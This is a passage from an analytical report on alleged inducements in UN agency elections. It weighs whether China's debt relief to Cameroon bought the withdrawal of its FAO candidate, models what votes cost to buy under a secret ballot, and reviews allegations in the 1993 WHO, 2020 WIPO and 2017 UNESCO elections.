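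Cameroon nevertheless did well compared with the rest of Africa. Acker and colleagues could confirm only $422 million of Chinese cancellations across the continent between 2013 and 2019, and Cameroon's $78.4 million would be almost a fifth of that. But their data are incomplete, and China does not regularly publish cancellations by country, so Cameroon's true share may be smaller.

A debtor has to apply to China's Ministry of Commerce for relief, and the ministry sends a delegation to compare records loan by loan. A committee led by the Finance Ministry then approves or rejects the request. A Chinese official told one of the three researchers that China turned down some countries whose economies were doing well. An official who wanted Moungui out of the race could therefore have offered to speed up Cameroon's application or threatened to block it. The cancellation would then have been an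 inducement even though it came from a standing programme. Xi's pledge gave China another reason to cancel the debt, but it does not rule out that someone attached a condition in Cameroon's case.

### The larger negotiation

If China did use debt to obtain the withdrawal, the Eximbank loans were a better instrument than the interest-free ones. They were much larger, and the two sides were still negotiating over them when Moungui withdrew.

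Cameroon had been struggling to service these loans. Eximbank stopped paying out money for Cameroonian projects in June 2018 because of arrears, according to AidData's *China Eximbank reschedules 18 government concessional loans and preferential buyer's credits*. Acker and colleagues dated this to early 2019, after Cameroon had stopped making payments. They also cited Cameroonian press reports that Biya had asked for a restructuring at the September 2018 summit.

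On 16 January 2019, two days before Yang met Biya, Cameroon's economy minister wrote to the Chinese ambassador, offering to repay 30% of the principal due to Eximbank between 2019 and 2021. An Eximbank delegation came to Cameroon in early April, about two weeks after Moungui's letter, and the two sides reached an agreement in principle. Under the final agreement, Cameroon would pay 30% of the principal due between July 2019 and March 2022 on schedule and defer the other 70%, which was 148 billion CFA francs ($253 million) across 18 loans.

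Cameroon still had to repay all of this money, but a delay can be valuable. Pokam gives 2% as the interest rate on Chinese preferential loans. If Cameroon would otherwise have had to borrow $253 million at an illustrative 7%, the deferral would have saved it about $13 million a year, or more than $60 million over five years. That is not far short of the amount cancelled in January.

The timing of the rescheduling also fits a purchase better than that of the January relief. If China granted relief in January in exchange for a withdrawal in March, it would have had to trust Cameroon to follow through. With the rescheduling, China could have waited for Moungui to withdraw before agreeing to anything, and the final terms used 30%, the share Cameroon had proposed before he withdrew.

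Even so, there is a good explanation for the rescheduling that doesn't involve the FAO election. Cameroon reportedly asked for it before nominating Moungui. Eximbank wanted its arrears paid, and Chinese contractors wanted the bank to resume payments on their projects. Cameroon cleared 52 billion CFA francs of arrears by April, so it paid China more that spring than China had forgiven in January.

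The rescheduling was also not especially generous, so Cameroon got a poor deal if it withdrew in exchange. It had to repay the deferred sums within the original life of the loans. The Republic of Congo, which had no candidate in the race, reached an agreement with Eximbank in April 2019 that gave it 15 extra years on eight loans and lower interest rates, but its finances were worse than Cameroon's and the IMF had made a restructuring a condition of its support. In 2018, Ethiopia had secured 30 years instead of 10 to repay the debt for its part of the railway to Djibouti.

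Acker and colleagues also found that Chinese lenders negotiate separately rather than as a single creditor, so Yang could not simply have set Eximbank's terms in Yaoundé. But the bank belongs to the Chinese state, and someone of his rank could have encouraged it to be flexible or to wait.

### Could goodwill explain the withdrawal?

Cameroon may have withdrawn Moungui to please China, without China setting any condition or making any promise. In early 2019 Cameroon owed China about a third of its public debt and was asking to defer a large part of the payments due. Biya would have known without being told that an African rival to China's candidate was unhelpful then.

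Cameroon also had a long record of siding with China. Pokam noted that it refuses to recognise Taiwan and that in July 2020 it signed a letter from 46 countries supporting Chinese policy towards the Uyghurs. He argued that China's aid to Cameroon depends partly on such support. His examples do not establish that China made any particular loan or debt cancellation conditional on it.

China's official account of the January meeting is compatible with both goodwill and a bargain. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry, Yang offered mutual support on each country's core interests and major concerns, and Biya was willing to coordinate more closely in multilateral affairs. This was probably stock language, since Xi had said almost the same thing about core interests and international coordination to all the African leaders at the September summit, though with the FAO election five months away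 it could also look like a reference to Moungui. The account doesn't mention the FAO, but that doesn't show the two sides didn't discuss it, because the account also leaves out the debt relief they agreed on during the visit.

Goodwill explains the African Union's endorsement and the two months between the cancellation and the withdrawal more easily than a January bargain does. It also fits Moungui's reference to Cameroon's bilateral interests. But it does not explain why Cameroon changed its mind when it did. Cameroon was already in difficulty with Eximbank when it nominated Moungui, and it was still seeking support for him in February. The FAO published the list of candidates in early March, and Moungui cited it at the start of his letter, so the final field may have persuaded him that he could not win. Or China may have asked Cameroon to withdraw him, as Africanews reported in July.

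A request that Cameroon withdraw would be an inducement only if a Chinese official tied it to the cancelled loans, the rescheduling or some other benefit. An official could have made that link in a single sentence in a private conversation, and Cameroon might have understood it even if no one stated it.

On the available evidence, the January cancellation was probably a routine measure that China would have taken even without the election. The most plausible account of the withdrawal is that China asked for it and Cameroon agreed because it depended on China. The main alternative is that Cameroon's candidate lacked votes. A bargain over the rescheduling is possible but has less support, and a direct exchange of the $78.4 million for the withdrawal fits the dates least well.

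### What the two governments have said

Hua presented the cancellation as a waiver of overdue debt, and CGTN Africa reported that it was meant to ease economic hardship in Cameroon. In his September speech, Xi had said that China attached no political strings to its aid to Africa and sought no selfish political gains from investment and financing there. That was not quite accurate, since his own pledge excluded countries that recognised Taiwan.

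Cameroon's government did not mention the cancellation in its account of Yang's visit and did not answer CNN's emails. In 2021 its economy minister, Alamine Ousmane Mey, said two new agreements with China, a grant and the formal record of the 2020 cancellation, were in line with Xi's commitments at the Beijing summit and a later summit on Covid-19. None of these statements deals with the FAO.

CNN found the initial lack of publicity suspicious and offered several possible reasons for it. Chinese internet users had complained about money going to Africa while millions of people in China were still poor, and other African debtors might have demanded the same treatment. Cameroon was also in political turmoil, with an opposition leader under arrest. Africanews' *China forgives Cameroon $78m out of $5.7bn total debt* (2019) reported the correct amount on 23 January, only five days after the meeting.

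Critics suspected China's motives from the beginning, but for other reasons. The economist Ariel Gnitedem told Africanews that China wanted to control the regional market and saw Cameroon as the gateway to it. Specialists interviewed by CNN pointed to Cameroon's position on the Gulf of Guinea, where a Chinese company was building a deep-water port at Kribi. *Eyebrows raised as China cancels $78m of Cameroon's debt* (Taylor, 2019) describes a similar concern, that China would gain more than Cameroon in the long run. The election was still five months away and Moungui had not withdrawn, so these critics had little reason to think of the FAO. They did, however, identify other possible motives for China's generosity to Cameroon.

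### What evidence would settle the matter?

No public document links the debt relief to the withdrawal, and no named witness appears to have described such an exchange. The missing evidence probably exists, because both the cancellation and the withdrawal had to pass through government offices.

An investigation could start with Cameroon's application to the Ministry of Commerce. If the Chinese committee had approved the full amount before 3 December 2018, China did not devise the relief to remove Moungui, though it could still have threatened to withhold it. It would be much more suspicious if the application had stalled and then gone through within days of Yang's visit. The date the two governments signed the cancellation also matters, because the January announcement may not have been the final step. China cancelled further loans in 2020, but the two governments did not sign that agreement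 until May 2021. If they signed the earlier agreement after 21 March 2019, China could have made its signature conditional on the withdrawal.

A list of every country that qualified under the 2018 pledge, with the dates and amounts of relief, would show whether Cameroon received special treatment. China could publish one without revealing any diplomatic conversation, but it has not regularly published even how much debt it has cancelled for each country.

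The most direct evidence would be the instructions Moungui received from Yaoundé between the African Union's endorsement in February and his letter of 21 March. Cameroon's notes of the meeting with Yang would also help, as would Eximbank's instructions to the delegation it sent in April. If any of these documents showed that debt relief was conditional on the withdrawal, it would prove a quid pro quo. A message that only asked Cameroon to support Qu would suggest ordinary diplomatic pressure, and one that discussed only Moungui's lack of votes would count strongly against the allegation.

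## Can support be bought when the ballot is secret?

A government that pays for another state's vote in an FAO election cannot check how that state voted. The delegate marks the ballot alone in a booth, and the FAO announces only the totals. The state can take the money, vote for the candidate it prefers and tell the buyer it kept its word. The buyer cannot prove otherwise, and it has no court to complain to.

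States break promises about votes even when nobody has paid for their support. When Australia lost its race for a Security Council seat in 1996, its ambassador blamed "rotten lying bastards". Malone, who oversaw Canada's successful campaign for a seat in 1998, reports in *Eyes on the Prize* (2000) that Paolo Fulci, an Italian ambassador known as the master of UN elections, advised discounting 10% of written promises and 20% of oral ones.

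A state may break its promise of a vote for reasons other than bad faith. According to Security Council Report's *Security Council Elections 2026* (2026), an official in the capital may promise a vote and fail to tell the diplomats who cast it, or a new government may not feel bound by its predecessor's promise. A rival may also make an offer late in the campaign. Because the ballot is secret, a buyer who receives fewer votes than promised cannot tell which states broke their promises or why.

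### What a buyer can see

Even when the ballot is secret, a state can support a candidate in ways that others can see. A public endorsement may influence other governments or discourage a rival, but the endorsing state can still vote for someone else. In 2019, at least 20 members of the G77 did not vote for the candidate their group had endorsed.

A withdrawal is also public and, at the FAO, hard to reverse, because a government cannot enter its candidate again once nominations have closed. Cameroon, for example, withdrew Moungui three weeks after the 2019 deadline. Withdrawals from Security Council races are less final, because states need no nomination and can join a deadlocked contest after several rounds. A withdrawal removes a rival but does not guarantee votes for the buyer's candidate, because the rival's supporters still vote in secret and some may choose another opponent.

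A buyer can also see who stays away. *Negative Vote Buying and the Secret Ballot* (Morgan and Vardy, 2012) models a buyer who can pay people not to vote. Paying for abstention was never the best strategy under an open ballot. Under a secret ballot, the buyer did best by paying lukewarm supporters to turn up and lukewarm opponents to stay home, and a larger share of the electorate voted against its own preferences.

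At the FAO, an absence affects the result about half as much as a changed vote. Denying Qu a majority in 2019 would have taken 25 absences among his supporters but only 13 changed votes. Only three members failed to cast a valid vote that year, so absences can have had little effect.

A photograph of a marked ballot can show others how a delegate voted, which is why phone bans exist and why the reports that China asked for such evidence in 2019 matter.

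### What would a secret vote cost?

A small model with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Suppose a state suffers a loss c, worth $1 million, when it acts against its preference, perhaps because it gets a worse Director-General or lets down an ally. A buyer who wants a withdrawal can pay once it is public, and a payment slightly above c is enough to leave the state better off.

When the ballot is secret, the buyer can see only whether its candidate won. Suppose it promises to pay a state if he does. The state would then be paid after a victory even if it had voted for someone else, so its vote affects the payment only by making victory slightly more likely. Call that increase in probability q. If the candidate has a 60% chance of winning with the state's vote and 58% without it, q is 0.02. A promise of $50 million is then worth $30 million on average to a state that keeps its word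 and $29 million to one that breaks it. The $1 million difference is just enough if c, the amount that would compensate the state for voting against its preference, is also $1 million. The promised payment must therefore be at least c/q, which is $50 million in this example.

If the buyer demands a photograph that proves the vote with probability 0.8, the payment must be at least c/0.8, or $1.25 million. This assumes a state that voted for someone else could not fake the photograph.

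| What the buyer pays for | Can the buyer see it? | Can the state go back on it? | Smallest payment if c is $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret vote, with payment if the candidate wins | No | Yes, without the buyer knowing | $50 million |
| Photographed vote | Usually | No | $1.25 million |
| Public endorsement | Yes | Yes, by voting differently | $1 million |
| Withdrawal after nominations close | Yes | Hardly | $1 million |

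The table uses the same c throughout, although a government would normally lose more by withdrawing its own candidate than by endorsing someone else's.

*B-Privacy* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of the formula for yes-or-no votes. A voter accepts a bribe only if its size, multiplied by how much the requested vote raises the chance of payment, covers the voter's expected loss. Bribery is therefore cheapest when the organizers publish every vote and most expensive when they publish only the winner.

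The FAO publishes vote totals as well as the winner, so a buyer could, for example, promise to pay if its candidate received at least 110 votes. If one vote had a 5% chance of deciding whether the candidate reached that number, the price would fall to $20 million. Totals can reveal even more where members have unequal numbers of votes. Breckenridge and colleagues studied organizations in which people vote in proportion to the cryptocurrency tokens they hold. From the exact totals alone, they could work out at least one voter's choice in 81% of 3,844 proposals. FAO members are protected from this because they have one vote each.

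How the price of a vote changes with q depends on where c comes from. If c reflects something fixed, such as the discomfort of betraying an ally, the price of a secret vote rises as q falls, reaching $1 billion when q is 0.001. But if the state cares only about who wins, c falls in proportion to q. A state that would lose $50 million under an unwanted Director-General loses an average of $1 million by voting for him when q is 0.02, and $50,000 when q is 0.001. The price of its secret vote is $50 million in both cases, while the price of a photographed vote falls from $1.25 million to $62,500.

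Votes are cheaper in small bodies. If 191 states chose between two candidates by tossing coins, one vote would settle the result about 6% of the time, and the payment would have to be about $17 million. In a body of 34, the size of the WHO's Executive Board, one vote would settle whether a candidate got a majority about 14% of the time, and the payment would be about $7 million. *On the Buyability of Voting Bodies* (Vardy and Morgan, 2007) likewise found that larger bodies are harder to buy when there is only one buyer, but that they can be easier to buy when rival buyers compete.

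The extreme case is the choice of the UN Secretary-General, because any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a candidate. PassBlue's *Backroom Deals Behind Secretary-General Candidate Races* (2026) says it is no secret that Council members try to extract promises from candidates in exchange for votes. A promise of a senior post is a payment on victory, because the candidate can keep it only after winning. But q may be close to 1 for a member with a veto, in which case a promise worth little more than c is enough. Geslain-Lanéelle's offer of an American deputy at the FAO also depended on her winning, but the US had only one of the 191 votes.

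### Why the real price may be lower

According to Security Council Report, candidates for the Security Council offer inducements such as development aid, and voters sometimes ask for them. At least some governments must therefore think a secret vote is worth paying for.

One reason is that many states keep promises they could safely break. If Fulci was right about how often states keep oral promises, a buyer who paid $1 million for each promise would spend only $1.25 million per vote delivered, without needing photographs of the ballots. This probably understates the buyer's cost, because many of the promises Fulci had in mind must have come from states that were happy to keep them. But Malone found that states honour vote trades about as often as other promises, even though nobody can check those votes either.

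Repeated dealings can strengthen the incentive. *Buying votes with imperfect local knowledge and a secret ballot* presents a model in which a broker makes future bribes depend on whether the candidate's votes reach a threshold. The broker needs results for small groups of voters, but not individual votes. The FAO counts all its members' votes together, so a buyer could not trace a shortfall to a particular group, such as the Pacific islands.

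The state has to trust the buyer too. If it thinks there is only an even chance that the buyer will pay after winning, the buyer has to promise twice as much, or $100 million. Dal Bó (2004) argued in *Bribing Voters* that a buyer who deals with many committees over the years has a reputation to protect. A large creditor fits that description well. Payment in advance would remove the state's risk, but also its incentive to vote as agreed, because it could keep the money however it voted.

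Some states may doubt that the ballot is secret. Ascencio and Chang, in *Does vote buying undermine confidence in ballot secrecy?*, argue, partly from a survey experiment in Mexico, that the offer of a bribe can itself create this doubt and so induce voters to comply. Diplomats probably know the voting procedure better than most citizens do, but even a slight suspicion would matter. If a state would sell its vote for a guaranteed $1 million, its price would be $10 million if it believed that the buyer had a 10% chance of discovering its vote and would pay only on proof.

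The ballot also hides a delegate's vote from the delegate's own government. Malone reports that experienced observers estimate that ambassadors who have no instructions, or ignore them, cast up to a third of the votes in Security Council elections. Such a delegate may lose almost nothing by changing sides, so a private gift could succeed where a payment to the government would fail. It could also undo a deal that another buyer had already made with that government. But gifts are unreliable. In 1998 Greece invited UN ambassadors on two cruises around the Greek islands, and about 110 accepted, but Greece still lost that year's Security Council election.

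Fear of exposure raises the price a government would demand for withdrawing its candidate. If it expected to lose $500,000 on average from a possible scandal, it would want at least $1.5 million.

Threats have the same problem as payments. A government could threaten to retaliate if its candidate loses, but a state that voted as told could still suffer, so the threatened harm would have to be at least $50 million on the model's original numbers. A threat that works never has to be carried out, so a powerful government can threaten harm far larger than any payment it could afford. But it would still have to convince dozens of states that it would punish them without knowing how they had voted.

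### Secret or open voting?

Open voting would solve the buyer's problem, and Dal Bó showed how cheap votes could then become. In his example, a developer needs two of three neighbours to approve a building project that they all oppose. The developer promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation if that vote turns out to be decisive. Each neighbour is then a penny better off voting yes, whatever the others do. All three vote yes, so no single vote is decisive and the developer pays only three pennies. The method works in a committee of any size unless the decision has to be unanimous.

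If the votes are secret, the developer can tie payment only to the result and has to compensate two of the three neighbours in full. If all 191 states in an electorate opposed a candidate, the buyer would have to compensate 96 of them. Open voting helps a buyer less if the buyer can offer only a fixed sum for each yes vote, because in the same model this costs as much as paying for the result.

Fixed sums can still work when voters expect one another to accept. In a three-member example in *Buying voters* (2024), if the bribe exceeds 8/27 (about 30%) of the largest loss a member could suffer, the only equilibrium is for all three to accept. Each member expects the others to sell and concludes that holding out would not change the result.

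Other models also favour secrecy. Seidmann (2009), in *A Theory of Voting Patterns and Performance in Private and Public Committees*, studied committees in which outsiders reward members for representing their interests. With two options, private voting served the organization's goals better than public voting. Felgenhauer and Grüner (2008), in *Committees and Special Interests*, found that restricting what interest groups know may reduce the bias towards them. Vardy and Morgan add that a secret ballot works well against competing buyers but much less well against a single one. A secret ballot would therefore have protected the FAO less in 2019 if China was the only government prepared to pay.

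The case for open voting is that a state's own public could also see how it voted. A parliament could ask why its government had supported a candidate, and journalists could compare votes with later loans. Inner City Press, a news site that covers the UN, has asked why countries that boast of not trading votes do not make their votes public. A government can disclose its choice, as Italy did privately to France and China in 2019, but nobody can verify the disclosure under a secret ballot.

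Dal Bó included this kind of accountability in his model. Suppose each of three voters loses $1 million if the wrong side wins, and another $3 million from public anger if they openly vote for it. The buyer's cheapest option is to pay two of them $4 million each. If public anger costs each voter only $500,000, the buyer can promise extra money for decisive votes, as the developer did, and pay $1.5 million in all. A secret vote with no accountability would cost the buyer $2 million. Open voting is therefore the better protection only if voters fear their own public enough.

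Dal Bó's own comparison is less favourable to open voting because he assumed that the public would replace the whole committee after a bad decision by secret ballot, which makes secret votes more expensive to buy as well. That assumption does not fit agency elections well, because citizens are unlikely to punish their government for an FAO result that it may have opposed.

Even under open voting, an inducement would probably cause little public anger, since few people follow who runs the FAO. It might even be popular, because a cancelled debt or a new road can benefit a country's citizens as well as its government. Dal Bó warned that a buyer able to fund public projects can compensate a whole constituency instead of its representative.

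Foreign governments pay closer attention. In 1990 Yemen voted openly in the Security Council against authorising force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Malone recounts that the US then ended its aid and several Arab countries expelled hundreds of thousands of Yemeni workers. Open voting for agency heads would probably increase such pressure on poor states more than it would increase scrutiny at home.

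## Which other agency elections have drawn allegations of inducement?

The most thoroughly investigated allegations outside the FAO concern the WHO in 1993, when Hiroshi Nakajima of Japan won a second term as Director-General. Britain's chief public auditor examined contracts that the WHO had given to members of its Executive Board before they voted, and published his findings. Allegations about the 2017 election at UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, and the 2020 election at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) rest on press reports and accusations by rival governments.

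The table ranks allegations rather than elections, because a single election can produce both strong and weak ones. The best-supported allegations come first.

| Election | Alleged benefit or threat | Accused | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO, 1993 | Contracts for Board members | Nakajima and Japan | External audit, which criticised the contracts but found no corruption |
| WHO, 1993 | Loss of trade | Japan | Specific accusation by the US government, which Japan denied |
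| WIPO, 2020 | Loss of aid and loans | United States | General accusation by named Chinese officials |
| UNESCO, 2017 | Free trip to Doha for Board members | Qatar | French media reports |
| WIPO, 2020 | Pressure on two candidates to withdraw | United States and allies | Unnamed people close to WIPO |
| WIPO, 2020 | Investment and jobs | China | Think-tank paper |
| WHO, 1988 | Bribery | Japan | A remark in a newspaper column |
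| UNESCO, 2017 | Bribes offered to 29 countries | Qatar | One Saudi newspaper |

### The WHO in 1993

Nakajima had led the WHO since 1988. His challenger was his deputy, Mohamed Abdelmoumène of Algeria. Nakajima dismissed Abdelmoumène when he announced his candidacy, according to IO BIO's *Nakajima, Hiroshi*, an entry in a biographical dictionary of heads of international organizations. The US and the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, considered Nakajima a poor manager and backed Abdelmoumène. Nakajima's supporters were nearly all developing countries. Japan was the only industrialised country that backed him, according to India Environment Portal's *Gruelling days ahead at WHO for Nakajima* (1993). Western donors asked Japan to withdraw him, which Godlee's *The World Health Organisation* (1994) called unprecedented.

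The Executive Board, which then had 31 members, voted by secret ballot on 20 January 1993 and renominated Nakajima by 18 votes to 13. The World Health Assembly still had to approve him in May, but this was normally a formality.

Reports then emerged that some of the Board members who had voted for Nakajima had received lucrative WHO contracts. *World health chief faces fraud inquiry* (Sheridan, 1993) reported that the Philippine member received $130,000 to write a history of recent health care in his country, the Sierra Leonean member received $40,000, and the member from the Seychelles received $21,000 to review the islands' health workforce. A WHO internal auditor had told Nakajima in a memo that the Philippine payment was "quite deplorable" and broke the organization's regulations. India Environment Portal put the Philippine contract at $150,000 and named the auditor as Helge Larsen, who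 thought the sum was out of proportion to the work.

The Philippine member, former health minister A. R. A. Bengzon, denied that the contract was irregular and told the Manila Times that he had supported Nakajima on his government's instructions. If so, the contract did not change his vote, though this does not explain why the WHO paid so much for the history.

Sierra Leone's government had told the country's member, G. Komba-Kono, to vote for Nigeria's health minister, Olikoye Ransome-Kuti, in line with a policy agreed among African states. He voted for Nakajima instead and lost his government job. Diplomats told Sheridan that Nakajima had then ordered WHO officials to find him a senior post. According to India Environment Portal, the WHO offered him one in Bangladesh, but he could not take it because other officials protested.

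Although the ballot was secret, Komba-Kono's disobedience was clear because Ransome-Kuti received no votes. But this also meant that every other African on the Board had ignored the agreed policy, so there must have been other reasons to abandon the Nigerian candidate. That makes it less likely that the $40,000 explains Komba-Kono's vote.

If all three members had voted for Abdelmoumène, he would have won by 16 votes to 15. But if Bengzon was following instructions, only two of the votes are in doubt, and Nakajima would have won without them, with 16 of the 31.

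### What the auditor found

Britain was among the governments that pressed for an independent enquiry, according to Hansard (1993), the British parliamentary record. Sir John Bourn, the WHO's external auditor and head of the UK's National Audit Office, carried it out. A spokesman for Nakajima said the auditors would look at every contract and research grant with any person or institution of the 31 nationalities on the Board. Bourn's report came out on 2 April, a month before the Assembly met.

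According to Godlee, Bourn found financial mismanagement and misuse of funds but no corruption, and he cleared Nakajima of any involvement. He also found that the number of contracts with Board members had doubled in the six months before the election. India Environment Portal's *The battle is won, but who won the war?* (1993) gives a steeper rise, to 65 contracts in those six months, three times the number in 1991. The higher figure may include contracts with institutions in the members' countries.

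The same article reports that Yuji Kawaguchi, the WHO's director of planning and a close associate of Nakajima, authorised at least six of the contracts. The auditors concluded that the WHO awarded these six without clear scrutiny or regard for cost. They did not directly link any contract to Nakajima.

Some later summaries of the audit were harsher. The Independent's *Britain drops audit of WHO over 'fraud'*, published in 1995, said the audit had found "improper letting" of contracts to Board members who voted for Nakajima. That is compatible with Godlee's account, because a contract can break an agency's rules without being payment for a vote. Bourn's failure to find corruption is also more convincing because he was a British public official with no obvious reason to protect Nakajima, whom Britain had opposed.

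The rise in contracts is suspicious, but it would be more suspicious if contracts with people from countries outside the Board had stayed level. Neither Godlee nor India Environment Portal gives that comparison. IO BIO mentions an allegation that 23 of the 31 Board members had received research contracts. Nakajima had only 18 supporters, so if this is right, at least five of the recipients voted against him, and their contracts either failed to buy votes or had nothing to do with the election.

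It is also unclear who paid for the contracts. In a newspaper column, *How WHO went from health to sickness*, Doyle (1995) wrote that the Japanese government had funded them, and in IO BIO's version of the allegation, Japan also awarded them. The reports from 1993, however, call them WHO contracts. If the money came from the WHO's ordinary budget, all its members were paying for the benefits, including those that wanted Nakajima replaced. A sitting head can hand out contracts and jobs without help from a government, but Abdelmoumène, whom Nakajima had dismissed, had no contracts or jobs to offer.

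Nakajima's travel raised a similar question about the use of WHO money. According to official records that Sheridan examined, Nakajima spent only 38 days in Geneva between 15 March and 31 December 1992. In that time he visited 19 countries, including Japan, where he went six times. A head of the WHO has many reasons to travel, and Sheridan conceded that nobody would have questioned the trips if senior officials had been happy with Nakajima's leadership.

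Nakajima's spokesmen and Japanese diplomats said there was nothing wrong with the campaign and called the complainants bad losers. They also hinted in private at anti-Japanese prejudice. After the audit, Nakajima again denied any improper conduct, Sheridan reported in *United Nations*.

In May the Assembly confirmed him by 93 votes to 58. Members had a month to read the audit before the vote, and most either accepted that it cleared him or did not think its criticisms serious enough to overturn the Board's choice. Reversing the result would have taken 18 changed votes in the Assembly, compared with three on the Board. Anyone planning to buy the post would therefore have concentrated on the Board, where the contracts went.

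Bourn resigned as the WHO's auditor in 1995 over a different matter, saying the organization's management had not cooperated with his enquiry into fraud and waste at its African regional office.

### Japan's alleged threats

Bourn audited the WHO's accounts, so he could not test allegations about what the Japanese government had said to other governments. The US State Department accused Japan of threatening to stop importing fish from the Maldives and coffee from Jamaica unless the two countries supported Nakajima. A spokesman for Japan's Foreign Ministry denied the accusation, according to IO BIO.

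The accusation came from a government that was campaigning for Abdelmoumène, but it named two countries and two products, which is more detail than most accusers have offered. Trade figures could not confirm it, because trade would not change if the threat worked.

In an allegation similar to the one about Cameroon, India Environment Portal cites a New York Times report of December 1992 that Japan had told Algeria it would freeze a $250 million loan if Abdelmoumène stayed in the race. Abdelmoumène did not withdraw, so Japan, if it made the threat, had to either freeze the loan or back down. Japanese and Algerian loan records should show which it did, which makes this threat easier to check than those alleged against the Maldives and Jamaica.

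The New York Times also reported that the Japanese side had threatened 21 of the 31 Board members or offered them favours. On the day of the Board's vote, The Independent wrote that money was "reputed to have changed hands". It is not clear how many of these stories came from the same diplomats.

Nakajima could have won without inducements. The Board had first chosen him in January 1988 by 17 votes to 13, with one abstention, which is almost the same result. The comparison is imperfect because the Board's membership changes every year, and because Doyle's column also mentions allegations of bribery and vote-rigging by Japan in 1988, though without details.

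After that first victory, Japan roughly doubled its contributions to the WHO, from $21.9 million in 1988–89 to $43.5 million in 1990–91. The money went to the organization rather than to the governments that had voted for Nakajima, although those that received WHO assistance may have benefited. Japan also had a motive unconnected with any bargain, since Nakajima was the first Japanese to head a UN body. TIME's *No. 2 for Dr. WHO* described his reappointment as a matter of national pride.

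Developing countries also had their own reasons to prefer Nakajima. He thought the WHO's large AIDS programme should not overshadow malaria and other diseases, and he wanted the regional offices to have more control over the programme. A commentator told Godlee that the developing world had had enough of outspoken, "strong man" leadership. These preferences would have split donors and recipients in much the same way as pressure from Japan.

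### WIPO in 2020

WIPO runs the international systems for filing patents and trademarks. Its Coordination Committee of 83 member states nominates the Director General, and as of the 2020 election the full membership had never rejected a nominee. The two leading candidates that year were Wang Binying of China, a senior WIPO official, and Daren Tang, the head of Singapore's intellectual property office.

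The US had no candidate but campaigned against Wang. Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group said that China's victory at the FAO had come as a nasty shock to Washington, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's Bid For WIPO Fails*. This time China complained of threats. A week before the vote, its ambassador in Geneva, Chen Xu, said the US had warned some small and medium-sized countries that voting for Wang would mean weaker relations with Washington or the loss of World Bank and IMF loans, the Associated Press (2020) reported. The day before Chen's statement, Zhao Lijian, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, said the US was threatening to cut aid, according to China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper.

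Both officials spoke on the record, but in the reported remarks neither named a country that had received such a warning. They also had an interest in making the charge before the vote, since it might have shamed the US into holding back or excused a defeat. The US is the largest shareholder in the World Bank and the IMF, so a small country might well take a warning about loans seriously, but the US does not have enough votes in either to block an ordinary loan by itself.

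American officials also accused China of stealing intellectual property and said that a Chinese head would discredit an agency whose job was to protect it. A government could accept this argument without being threatened with a loss of aid, especially if its own companies held many patents.

The US and its allies were also pressing the Japanese and Estonian candidates to withdraw in favour of Tang, people close to WIPO told the South China Morning Post for *Horse trading and arm twisting*. Both candidates had left the race by the time the committee met on 4 March, when WIPO listed six candidates, from China, Singapore, Colombia, Ghana, Kazakhstan and Peru. The article mentions pressure but no payment or threat, and Japan and Estonia may have wanted to defeat Wang as much as Washington did.

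Kazakhstan's candidate withdrew just before the first round. Peru's candidate came last and was eliminated, and the candidates from Colombia and Ghana then withdrew. Those last two withdrawals need less explanation than Moungui's withdrawal from the FAO race, because both candidates had just seen how many votes they had.

Tang won the second round by 55 votes to 28. Threats would have changed the outcome only if they had moved at least 14 votes to him, a sixth of the committee. Chen said that the result was "not a defeat". Mike Pompeo, the US Secretary of State, praised Tang as an effective advocate for intellectual property, according to the Associated Press.

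China faced accusations too. *Chinese Leadership of WIPO*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, urged the US to counter Chinese efforts to win support through "offers of investment and jobs", but the passage does not identify any offer. Peter Navarro, a White House adviser, expected Beijing to compete for future UN posts partly through candidates from countries "deeply in debt to China", as quoted in the South China Morning Post's *UN intellectual property agency the latest battleground*. That is a prediction about whom indebted countries would nominate, not evidence of how they had voted. Chen replied that China had no intention of dominating the UN.

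If China did offer inducements, they were not enough for Wang to win. Wang received about a third of the votes, whereas Qu had won 57% at the FAO nine months earlier. The two electorates were different, and by 2020 governments had a new reason for caution. Godement (2020), in *China and the UN System*, pointed out that Chinese nationals already headed four of the UN's 15 specialized agencies, and no other country had more than one. Even so, Godement thought few people had expected such a clear result. China was a large lender, but its economic weight evidently could not secure a majority when a rival power was campaigning just as hard.

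### UNESCO in 2017

UNESCO's Executive Board, which has 58 members, nominates the Director-General by secret ballot. In October 2017, Hamad bin Abdulaziz al-Kawari, a former culture minister of Qatar, unexpectedly led the first round with 19 votes in a field of seven candidates.

French media reported that week that Qatar had recently invited several Board members on an all-expenses-paid trip to Doha. Al Arabiya's *French media cast doubts over Qatari bid to grab top UNESCO position* (2017) quotes the France 24 version, which also says that two lobbying firms, Portland and ESL & Network, had promoted Qatar's candidate. The trip would have personally benefited those who went, but a visit to a candidate's country can also be part of an ordinary campaign. The reports do not say that Qatar asked for anything in return.

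Several outlets, including Arab News, repeated the story but attributed it to the same French reports. Al Arabiya and Arab News are both Saudi-owned. Saudi Arabia, Egypt and two other Arab states had cut ties with Qatar four months earlier, so their governments and media had good reason to publicise anything that embarrassed Qatar.

Egypt also had a candidate, Moushira Khattab, who was eliminated when she lost to Audrey Azoulay of France by 31 votes to 25. Egypt demanded an inquiry into "violations" but did not make clear what they were, according to Egyptian Streets' *Egypt's Moushira Khattab Fails to Win UNESCO Director General Position* (2017). It then supported Azoulay against al-Kawari. DW's *Audrey Azoulay selected as next UNESCO head*, published after the member states confirmed her in November, also mentions the request for an official inquiry. No findings appear to have been published.

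Azoulay won the final round by 30 votes to 28. Two changed votes would have given al-Kawari the nomination, so even a few successful inducements could have brought Qatar close to victory. But al-Kawari also had the ordinary advantages of eight years as a minister and a term as ambassador to UNESCO, where he would have come to know how its members worked.

The most dramatic allegation has the least evidence. Egypt Today (2017) reported a claim by the Saudi newspaper Okaz that Qatar had offered bribes to 29 countries, exactly half the Board, including the US. Al-Kawari never had more than 28 votes, so if the claim is true, at least one of the 29 either refused the offer or accepted it and didn't vote for him. Egypt Today's summary gives no evidence for the claim.

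### Does aid rise around international votes?

Researchers also look for inducements by comparing the aid that many countries receive when their votes are valuable with what they receive at other times. The best-known studies concern the UN Security Council. Ten of its 15 members are elected for two-year terms, so researchers can observe the same country with and without a vote.

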